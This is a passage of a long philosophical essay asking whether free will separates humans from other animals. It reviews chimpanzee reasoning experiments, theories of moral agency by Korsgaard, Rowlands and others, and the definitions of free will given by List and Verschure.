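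404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes another experiment, in which the chimpanzees got a further clue in favour of a box. The clue was either a repeat, such as a second shake of the box, or new information, such as the sight of another piece of food dropping in. The chimpanzees were more likely to switch when the information was new, so they weren't simply counting clues.

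The test of undermining defeaters involved 22 chimpanzees and had two versions. In one, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that place. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a transparent screen, which left the evidence unchanged. In the other, the chimpanzee chose a place because something rattled there, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone or a leaf. The chimpanzees switched to the other place more often after the picture or the stone than after the transparent screen or the leaf (χ² = 16.27), and the effect was about the same in both versions.

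Niederl and Virányi object that the new information overrides the old evidence rather than just undermining it. This is a fair criticism of the version with the picture, since a chimpanzee that sees a picture where it thought there was an apple has learned that the apple isn't there. The version with the stone is better because, although a stone and a leaf are equally inedible, only the stone could have made the noise. The chimpanzees seem to have understood that the stone explained the rattle, which left them no reason to expect food.

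The chimpanzees could have done this by thinking only about stones and noises. A chimpanzee can infer that the stone made the sound without also thinking that the sound was poor evidence. But a person who finds a stone in the box probably also thinks about the stone rather than the evidence, and philosophers still count her as responding to reasons. If the same standard applies to both species, this experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees meet it.

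In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (2024), Jones and Call let chimpanzees choose a cup and then swap their choice for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees swapped more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (2022), Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues used lenses to make a reward look bigger from one side of a box than from the other. When the second view conflicted with their first choice, apes and five-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, looked into the boxes from above before choosing again.

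Children and chimpanzees differed most clearly when a partner disagreed with them. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that O'Madagain's team found that children then rechecked the boxes, while chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. In a later experiment, described in the 2026 abstract, chimpanzees did take account of a competitor's choice, and changed their minds more when the competitor had evidence and they had none. This effect was much weaker (z = 2.02, with about a 4 per cent probability of arising by chance). People may be unusual in how readily they treat another's opinion as a reason, which would help explain why they argue so much.

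All these experiments concern reasons for believing something. The chimpanzee always acts because it wants the food, and no experimenter has tested whether it can consider if that desire is a good enough reason to take the food.

### Asking whether one should

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that only humans can ask whether a desire justifies acting, an ability she calls normative self-government. A frightened animal sees something as dangerous and runs, but a frightened person can notice that fear is making her want to run and ask whether she should. Aquinas had a similar ability in mind when he said that animals cannot judge their own judgement. Frankfurt's second-order volitions are also similar, but they concern which desire a person wants to act on rather than whether a desire justifies acting.

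The primatologist Frans de Waal objected that human morality grew out of social instincts that other animals share. He compared Korsgaard to someone who climbs a tower and then declares that only the top deserves to be called a tower (recounted in Simoneau-Gilbert 2025, *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*). But an ability can evolve from simpler ones and still be new, so Korsgaard can accept de Waal's account of evolution and reserve the term "moral agency" for creatures that govern themselves by principles.

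Children are a more serious difficulty. A four-year-old who comforts a crying friend has probably not asked whether her sympathy justifies it. Simoneau-Gilbert argues that anyone who sets a threshold for moral agency has to say at what age people cross it, and that any answer will get some cases wrong. She concludes that moral agency comes in degrees, and that some animals have it, though much less than most people do.

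Her opening example is an experiment that Stanley Wechkin, Jules Masserman and William Terris reported in 1964. Rhesus monkeys could get food by operating a device that also gave another monkey a painful shock. Most stopped using it. One went without food for five days and another for twelve.

Simoneau-Gilbert thinks that emotional contagion, the tendency to feel what another creature is feeling, can give animals access to the moral fact that the other's suffering is bad. The monkey doesn't need the concept of badness. It suffers along with the other monkey, and its distress is about that monkey's suffering. Critics can reply that the monkey may only have wanted to end its own discomfort. An experimenter could test this by giving the monkey a shutter that blocks the sight and sound of the other monkey. A monkey that only wanted relief should close the shutter and eat.

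### Moral motives without responsibility

Rowlands, in *Sorell vs Rowlands*, agrees with the philosopher Tom Sorell that moral behaviour means acting for certain kinds of reason, but thinks some animals do this. His best-known example is a dog in Chile that went into traffic on a busy highway and dragged an injured dog to safety. Rowlands thinks a dog's concern can be a moral reason if it tracks a moral truth. If the rescuer's concern is not misplaced, then it is true that the other dog's distress is bad, whether or not the rescuer could ever think so.

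Rowlands calls such animals moral subjects. He reserves the term "moral agent" for creatures that can understand and evaluate what they are doing. In his view, only moral agents deserve praise or blame, so he can admire the dog without blaming other dogs for how they behave.

The usual objection is that an animal that can't examine its motives can't control them. Rowlands compares the character Myshkin, who is kind but never reflects on his kindness, with Marlow, who inspects his motives and judges them by moral principles. Marlow seems to have more control. But Rowlands asks what gives Marlow control over his inspecting and judging, which may depend on influences he knows nothing about. If he inspected those influences too, the same question would apply to that inspection. Watson raised a similar objection to Frankfurt's higher-order desires.

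Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, accepts that reflection alone doesn't give anyone control, but thinks Rowlands has undermined his own position. Rowlands is a compatibilist who says that understanding is what makes people responsible. If Marlow's judgements are as inevitable as Myshkin's impulses, it is hard to see why understanding should make Marlow more responsible than Myshkin.

Schrynemakers proposes that dogs and people share a power to cause an action without anything making them do so. The Chilean dog had a motive to help and a motive to run away, and it selected between them unconsciously. People can also select consciously, in light of principles, which is why only they deserve praise and blame.

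A compatibilist can answer her criticism without this power. Marlow's understanding lets him change his conduct when someone shows him that it is wrong, and blame may require no more than that. Watching the dog also cannot test her proposal, for the same reason that it cannot test Steward's two-way power. The dog would have run into the road the same way if its concern was simply stronger than its fear.

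Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, raises the opposite objection to Rowlands. On one popular theory, people deserve praise or blame for the good or ill will that their acts express. If the dog acted out of concern for another's suffering, it expressed good will, so the theory implies that it deserves praise. Rowlands could require more than good will for praise, but then he would need to explain why the dog's motive still counts as moral. Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, argues that Rowlands's moral subjects respond to moral reasons without acting for them. She also thinks that he requires too much for responsibility, because few people are fully autonomous in their moral thinking either.

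In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) extend Fischer and Ravizza's account to explain why we hold some people more responsible than others. If responsibility varies with responsiveness to reasons, a dog might deserve a very small amount of praise. Simoneau-Gilbert separates moral agency from responsibility, but she tentatively suggests that we may be justified in holding some domesticated animals responsible for some of what they do.

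### Norms among chimpanzees

An animal could also respond to moral reasons by following a norm, a rule about how members of the group should behave. Restraint alone is weak evidence of a norm, because the animal may just fear retaliation.

In a recent study at Ngamba Island, a chimpanzee could pull a rope to take a tray of pineapple from another that was eating from it. Primatology.net's *Chimpanzees Stole Pineapple 61% of the Time From Friends, 70% From Strangers* (2026) reports that the chimpanzees always pulled the tray away when nobody was eating from it. Bassi (2026), in *Chimpanzees steal less pineapple from their friends*, presents the study as evidence about the origins of friendship. That interpretation seems right, because a rule against stealing would protect strangers as well. The chimpanzees still stole from their friends most of the time, but in sparing them more often than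 strangers they were a little like Tony, who recognised pain as a reason in some victims and not in others.

A better sign of a norm is that bystanders object when someone breaks it. In 2012 Katrin Riedl and colleagues let chimpanzees punish a thief by pulling its food out of reach. Dominant chimpanzees often did so when the thief had robbed them, but not when it had robbed another chimpanzee. Young children do object when someone breaks a rule, even if it doesn't affect them. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues showed children how to play a simple game, then had a puppet play it wrongly. Three-year-olds protested and told the puppet how to play it correctly.

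Chimpanzees may have some sense that certain acts are unacceptable. In 2015 Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues found that chimpanzees looked longer at films of other chimpanzees killing an infant than at films of other aggression or of hunting. But they didn't seem more agitated, and they may have looked longer because the scene was unusual. So far there is good evidence that chimpanzees resent what others do to them, but little evidence that they hold each other to rules.

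### Freedom or only accountability

If people can respond to moral reasons and other animals can't, or barely can, that would explain why we blame people and not dogs, but it wouldn't show that people are freer. *Good Dog*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, observes that when a dog kills a child, people have the dog destroyed for safety and not because they think it is to blame.

Many choices have nothing to do with morality. A woman choosing between two flats compares the rent, the light and the journey to work. If an injury destroyed her understanding of right and wrong but left her other abilities intact, she could still choose a flat as before, and it would be strange to say that she no longer chose it freely. We would excuse her for being cruel, but we also excuse the man in Aristotle's example who gives a friend poison because he believes it is medicine. He has full control of his hands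 but lacks knowledge. Fischer and Ravizza themselves treat knowledge as a separate condition for responsibility, so moral understanding may be part of that condition rather than part of control.

Kurki and Siemieniec (2025), in *Towards An Agency Turn in Animal Law*, distinguish what a creature needs to count as an agent from what follows if it does. The main consequence of being a moral agent is responsibility. A demanding standard may be right for deciding whom to hold responsible, for example when judging some people with psychopathy, without being a standard for who is free.

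The opposing argument is that free will includes receptivity to moral reasons, because a creature can guide its conduct only by what it can recognise. A colour-blind man who sorts red and green wires into two trays controls where he puts each wire, but not whether the red ones end up together. Similarly, a dog may control whether it bites without controlling whether it does something cruel. If free will is the control that people need to deserve blame, and blame is for doing wrong, then free will must include control over whether they do wrong, which requires receptivity to moral reasons.

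This argument shows that a lack of moral understanding can be a lack of control, but only over one feature of a creature's actions. The man with the wires still controls his hands, and the dog still controls its jaws. Whether a creature can respond to moral reasons is therefore relevant to its freedom if free will means the control that blame requires. If free will means control over one's actions in general, this ability determines only whether the creature is accountable.

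Korsgaard could answer that the ability to question one's reasons extends well beyond morality. The woman choosing a flat can ask whether she should care so much about impressing her friends, which gives her more control over an ordinary choice. This is a better argument for a difference in freedom between humans and other animals, but it rests on the ability to question any motive, moral or not. The experiments with rattling boxes show that chimpanzees reconsider their beliefs, but nobody has found a way to tell whether they also reconsider their desires.

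## Definitions that combine several capacities

Chimpanzees reconsider their beliefs, rats compare routes and cuttlefish wait for better food, but nobody has found an animal that can do everything an ordinary adult human can. Free will might therefore be a combination of capacities that only humans have in full, though many animals have some of them.

A combination of capacities might exclude other animals because it includes one capacity that none of them has. That capacity alone would then separate humans from other animals, and we could drop the rest. Combining capacities helps to separate humans only if each capacity is found in some other animal but no other animal has all of them.

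Combining capacities also makes a test harder for people to pass. If a definition has six parts, and 95 per cent of adults pass each part independently of the others, only 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent, will pass all six. The real figure would probably be higher, since people who do well on one part tend to do well on others, but a long list of requirements can easily exclude ordinary people.

### What people mean by free will

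The psychologists Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle tried to find out which combination ordinary people have in mind. In a 2010 study, they asked American students to explain in a few lines what it means to have free will. About two-thirds mentioned making a choice or decision, roughly a third mentioned doing what one wants, and slightly fewer mentioned being free from constraints. In a second study, students responded to a claim that neuroscience had shown free will to be an illusion. Monroe and Malle found no sign that the students' idea of free will involved a soul or uncaused choices.

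In 2014 Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Malle asked participants to judge imaginary agents, including people and robots, that differed in how well they could choose and in how likely they seemed to have a soul. Participants' judgements about free will and blame depended strongly on whether the agent could choose, and hardly at all on whether they thought it had a soul.

*What does "free will" mean?* (2025) reports a similar result from 197 Americans, who read about people influenced by things outside their control. Most participants thought a person still had free will when influenced by their preferences, by their genes or brain function, or by advertising, but most denied it when the influence was a drug that made the person compliant. In *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, the first systematic review of such research, Lam and Yeung conclude that psychologists have made considerable progress in defining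 what ordinary people mean by the term.

Hardly anyone seems to have asked people directly whether animals have free will. The closest evidence comes from a 2007 survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, in which people compared the minds of various characters. They rated a chimpanzee and a dog well below adult humans, but above a five-month-old baby, on a group of capacities that included self-control, planning and memory.

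Taken literally, the ordinary concept of free will includes dogs, because a dog off its lead can choose to chase a stick or stay and sniff a tree, and do whichever it wants without anyone holding it back. The concept would exclude dogs if "choice" meant something more demanding, such as choosing after weighing reasons. Most of the students Monroe and Malle surveyed said that free will involves choosing, but we can't tell from this how much thought they think a choice needs.

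### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List gives a more precise definition. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, requires three things:

- Intentional agency: the creature pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

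A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three conditions, while a sleepwalker doesn't.

List thinks a creature can have alternatives even if physics is deterministic, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the creature. Suppose a dog at a pond wants a stick on the far side, and the dog could be in any of four physical states. Under the laws of nature, it will go left if it is in state 1 or 2, and right if it is in state 3 or 4. If it is in state 3, physics allows it only to go right. But the description "a dog that wants the stick and can see both ways round" fits all four states, so at that level both routes are possible. List argues that the level of beliefs and desires is the relevant one for free will.

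An incompatibilist will reply that the dog is in fact in state 3, and that describing it less exactly doesn't give it the power to go left. The reply has some force, because a rough description of a roulette wheel also leaves every number open. List doesn't count the wheel as free, since it has no beliefs or desires, but this means his definition relies mainly on agency, rather than openness, to decide what is free.

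List's condition of causal control is easier to test. If he raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee, his intention caused the movement if he would not have raised his arm without it, and would still have raised his arm with it in slightly different circumstances, such as a few of his brain cells firing differently. A rat meets the condition if it works less for a food it has come to dislike, but not if it keeps working for it out of habit.

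List attributes free will only where explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and choices works better than explaining it without them. This excludes a thermostat, because although one can say that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "decides" to switch on the heating, a mechanical explanation is simpler and works just as well. The criterion resembles Morgan's canon, and it raises the worry that an animal could lose its free will when someone publishes a better model of associative learning. List can answer that a good explanation is evidence of an ability and doesn't create it, so a better model would show that we had been wrong about the animal.

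Rats probably meet all three conditions for at least some of what they do, and List accepts that non-human animals can have free will. But he thinks they arguably lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires, so if there is a line between humans and other animals, he draws it at responsibility, not free will.

### Verschure's six capacities

Paul Verschure, a neuroscientist at Miguel Hernández University in Spain, gives a much more demanding definition. In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, he redefines free will as six control abilities that evolved to cope with a social world, where success depends on working out what others intend. He proposes that all six are necessary and that each comes in degrees.

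| Capacity | What it requires | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Simulating what might happen, without being tied to what is happening now | The creature only reacts to stimuli |
| Endogenous drive | Goals that come from the creature's own needs | It pursues goals that something else supplies |
| Leeway | Generating several possible actions from its own experience | It has only one option |
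| Normative self-governance | Working out others' states and norms, and holding back impulses that conflict with them | It acts on its desires without evaluating them |
| Diachronic integrity | Keeping to intentions and commitments over time | Its plans dissolve at the first distraction |
| Experiential ownership | Recognising its actions and their results as its own | It acts but can't tell that it was the one who acted |

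Verschure regards breaking a promise as a failure of both integrity and self-governance, because a promise ties a present intention to a future act and to another person.

In a companion paper, Verschure (2026), in *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, turns these definitions into equations. Leeway depends partly on how widely the creature spreads its consideration over possible plans. If it has room for *N* plans and gives plan *i* a share *pᵢ*, this breadth is

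*B* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log *N*

Suppose a woman has room for eight plans and considers four of them equally. Her breadth is log 4 / log 8, or 2/3. If she could think of only one plan, her breadth would be 0. Leeway is this breadth multiplied by a measure of how far her brain can explore beyond its starting options.

Diachronic integrity measures how well she then narrows the options down. It multiplies three numbers: how many steps ahead she thinks, as a share of the most she could manage; how much her breadth has fallen, as a share of where it started; and how coherent her thinking stays. If she thinks six steps ahead out of a possible ten, narrows four equal plans to two, and has a coherence of 0.8, her score is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.24. Settling on a single plan would double it to 0.48. She would score 0 if she considered many plans without narrowing them down, or if she had only one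 plan to begin with.

For self-governance, Verschure adds up physical and social considerations, giving the social ones a weight *β* and the physical ones a weight 1 − *β*. If the woman is hungry and sees a slice of cake she has promised to a friend, her hunger might count 0.6 in favour of eating it and her friend's disappointment 0.9 against. With a *β* of 0.5, the balance is 0.30 − 0.45, which favours leaving the cake. With a *β* of 0.1, it is 0.54 − 0.09, which favours eating it. Verschure thinks *β* must not be too close to 0, as it is in a psychopath, or to 1, as it is in a sycophant.

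Verschure also proposes a test, the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy. The tester starts by assuming that the creature has no autonomy, then interferes with one capacity at a time. For leeway, for example, the tester would change the breadth of options and the reach of the search separately, and check that each affects leeway as the theory predicts. The tester has to show that the right internal quantity changed and that the behaviour depended on it, because a system could merely imitate good behaviour. A creature passes only if it falls within the acceptable range on all six capacities.

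The test doesn't require language, so an experimenter could in principle give it to a chimpanzee. But the internal quantities would be very hard to measure in any brain, and when the tester can't measure them well enough, Verschure counts the result as "not identified", neither a pass nor a fail. He predicts that a typical human would pass on all six, but nobody has yet taken the full test.

Verschure says that other animals meet the demands "in part and in degree". This seems right for most of the list. Hungry rats have needs of their own, and the brain activity that Verschure connects with leeway and integrity includes the kind that researchers recorded in rats approaching a fork. Animals are most likely to fail at self-governance, because there is little evidence that even chimpanzees hold one another to norms. If they do fail there, the other five capacities do little more to separate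 humans from other animals.

Even self-governance has simpler components that other animals share. Verschure cites a 2005 study by Tanya Behne and colleagues, in which nine-month-old infants were more impatient with an adult who teased them with a toy than with one who kept dropping it by accident. A year earlier, Josep Call and colleagues had found a similar difference in chimpanzees when an experimenter either refused to hand over food or tried and failed. Both infants and chimpanzees seem to distinguish unwillingness from inability, though this is much less than governing themselves by a norm.

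List and Verschure also apply their definitions to AI. List thinks that some AI systems could have free will, if the best explanation of their behavior treats them as agents that choose. Verschure thinks no current system comes close to having it, because people supply its goals and norms.

### Where to set the bar

List's definition includes rats, and Verschure's may exclude some people. A newborn baby has needs of its own but can't follow norms or keep to a plan. A person with severe dementia may forget an intention before acting on it. If we loosen the definition to include them, it will be hard to exclude chimpanzees. Animal ethicists call this the argument from marginal cases.

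It is not always clear who fails to meet these definitions. In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things after they have lost the ability to plan their lives. Such a person might fail the requirement of integrity and still care about being useful to others. Psychopaths are also a disputed case. In 1995 James Blair reported that a group of them failed to distinguish moral rules, such as those against hitting, from mere conventions, such as those about school uniform. But in 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave prisoners a task of this kind and told them how many of the acts were moral violations, and those with higher psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest. Psychopaths may therefore recognise moral reasons but fail to act on them because they don't care.

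One reply is to judge each species by its typical adults. This is reasonable for comparing humans in general with chimpanzees in general. We say that humans walk on two legs, although babies crawl and some adults use wheelchairs. But if free will is a kind of control, the man with dementia can't have it just because his neighbours do. The philosopher James Rachels made a similar point about animals in 1990. He imagined a chimpanzee that learned to read and speak English and wanted to go to university, and argued that rejecting it because other chimpanzees can't read would be absurd.

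Another reply is that free will comes in degrees, as Verschure, Brembs and Hills all think, so we don't have to say that a child acquires it at a particular age. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, offer a five-level scale for agency. It runs from the self-maintenance of every living cell to the ability to follow goals conceived in advance, which they associate especially with humans. But the bottom of their scale includes the growth of grass, which has nothing to do with choosing. A scale of free will would need to start higher and measure something that matters to control.

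If several capacities matter, it may also be impossible to rank creatures on a single scale. A psychopath might make long-term plans but ignore other people's interests, while a chimpanzee might plan only a few hours ahead but care for its companions. Verschure's test would give each of them six results. To say which is freer, we would have to decide how much weight to give foresight relative to concern for others, and we can't settle that by experiment.

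An all-or-nothing status can depend on a capacity that comes in degrees. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called a quality a "range property" if everything within certain limits has it equally. For example, some points inside a circle are nearer the middle than others, but all of them are equally inside. Adults who differ in self-control might likewise be equally responsible, provided they all have enough. This doesn't settle how much self-control is enough.

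The remaining option is to judge each individual separately, even if some chimpanzees then count as having free will, as most adult humans do, and some humans don't. This fits the idea of free will as control better than judging by species does. Saying that people with dementia lack the control that blame requires may seem cruel, but their suffering matters no less, just as babies deserve care whether or not they have free will. The drawback is that free will would no longer separate humans from other animals, even if most humans had it and very few animals did.

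### Animals and the idealised human

Whatever threshold we set, we have to decide what human performance to compare animals with. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2013 that researchers often measure animals against an exaggerated idea of what people do. He called this "anthropofabulation", a blend of anthropocentrism and confabulation, because people tend to invent flattering accounts of their own thinking. Słuszkiewicz makes the same criticism of using free will to separate humans from animals.

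A 2005 experiment by Francisco Silva and colleagues shows how this can happen. Chimpanzees had learned to push food out of a tube with a stick while keeping it away from a hole. When researchers turned the tube over, the hole was at the top and harmless, but the chimpanzees kept avoiding it. Many people concluded that the chimpanzees didn't understand the hole. Silva's team gave adult humans similar problems, and they often avoided the harmless hole too. They presumably understood it, but avoiding it had no disadvantage. The same may be true of the chimpanzees that steadied a platform when it wasn't in danger.

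Buckner's criticism applies to several definitions of free will. People who buy the same brand of coffee every week, or realize what they intended only after acting, would do badly on a test that required full deliberation each time. The criticism may also apply to Verschure's acceptable ranges, since he takes the human brain as his model and nobody has yet measured where ordinary people fall relative to those ranges.

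A fair comparison of humans and chimpanzees can still find a difference between them. Both act largely from habit in ordinary life, but people at their best write constitutions and keep vows for fifty years, and no chimpanzee does anything similar. A definition based on capacity should compare the best that each species can do, as long as the experimenter gives the chimpanzee a real chance to show its abilities.

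### Language and culture

People write constitutions and make vows in words, so a combined test might just detect language. It could also detect a particular culture. *The weirdness of belief in free will* (Berniūnas et al., 2021) compared the English phrase "free will" with its nearest equivalents in Lithuanian, Hindi, Chinese and Mongolian. Only the Lithuanian phrase referred to much the same concept. The paper also found that about nine in ten participants in studies of belief in free will came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. These findings are a problem for Verschure's claim that people in different cultures broadly agree on what free will is. They don't show that Mongolians have less control over what they do, because people can have an ability without having a word for it.

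Some experiments fit Yudanin's view that language is what makes human freedom possible, and not only a way of reporting control. In 1995 Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson let a chimpanzee point to one of two dishes of sweets. The dish it chose went to another chimpanzee and it got the remaining one, so it would get more by pointing to the smaller amount. The two chimpanzees they tested kept pointing to the larger amount. But when the researchers replaced the sweets with numerals the chooser had learned, it immediately began choosing the smaller number. Stephanie Carlson and colleagues reported in 2005 that symbols also helped three-year-olds with a similar task.

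The symbol seems to have let the chimpanzee think about the sweets without being so strongly drawn to them. Human language has symbols for almost everything, including desires, promises and events that haven't happened. A woman who puts down a drink after telling herself "I'll regret this tomorrow" may be doing something similar. If words give people more control over their actions, a test that favours language users could be measuring a real difference in freedom.

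Language can also help people understand one another's minds, which Verschure's self-governance requires. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned an early form of a new sign language with few signs for mental states. These adults were worse than younger signers at predicting what somebody with a false belief would do, but they improved after learning more of these signs. People who have learned to reason about other minds may no longer need language to do it, though. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man who could barely use grammar after brain damage but still passed tests of reasoning about causes and about other people's beliefs.

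These cases suggest how to check whether a combined test measures control or only speech. A man like Varley and Siegal's patient should pass if he still runs his own life, and a fluent speaker who has lost control of his life should fail. A test that gave the opposite results would be detecting language. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a fluent speaker of this kind, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and surgery. He scored highly on intelligence tests, but he lost one job after another and could take hours to decide where to eat.

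Culture is harder to separate from control, because some kinds of control depend on other people. Verschure checks his definition against three basic freedoms proposed by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, which are the freedoms to move away, to disobey, and to create new social arrangements. Young chimpanzees leave one group for another, and dogs disobey their owners. Creating a new social order seems to be distinctively human, but Verschure notes that groups exercise this freedom, not just individuals. A woman alone on an island could still refuse, plan and change her mind, but she would fail a definition that required her to create a new social order, because that takes other people.
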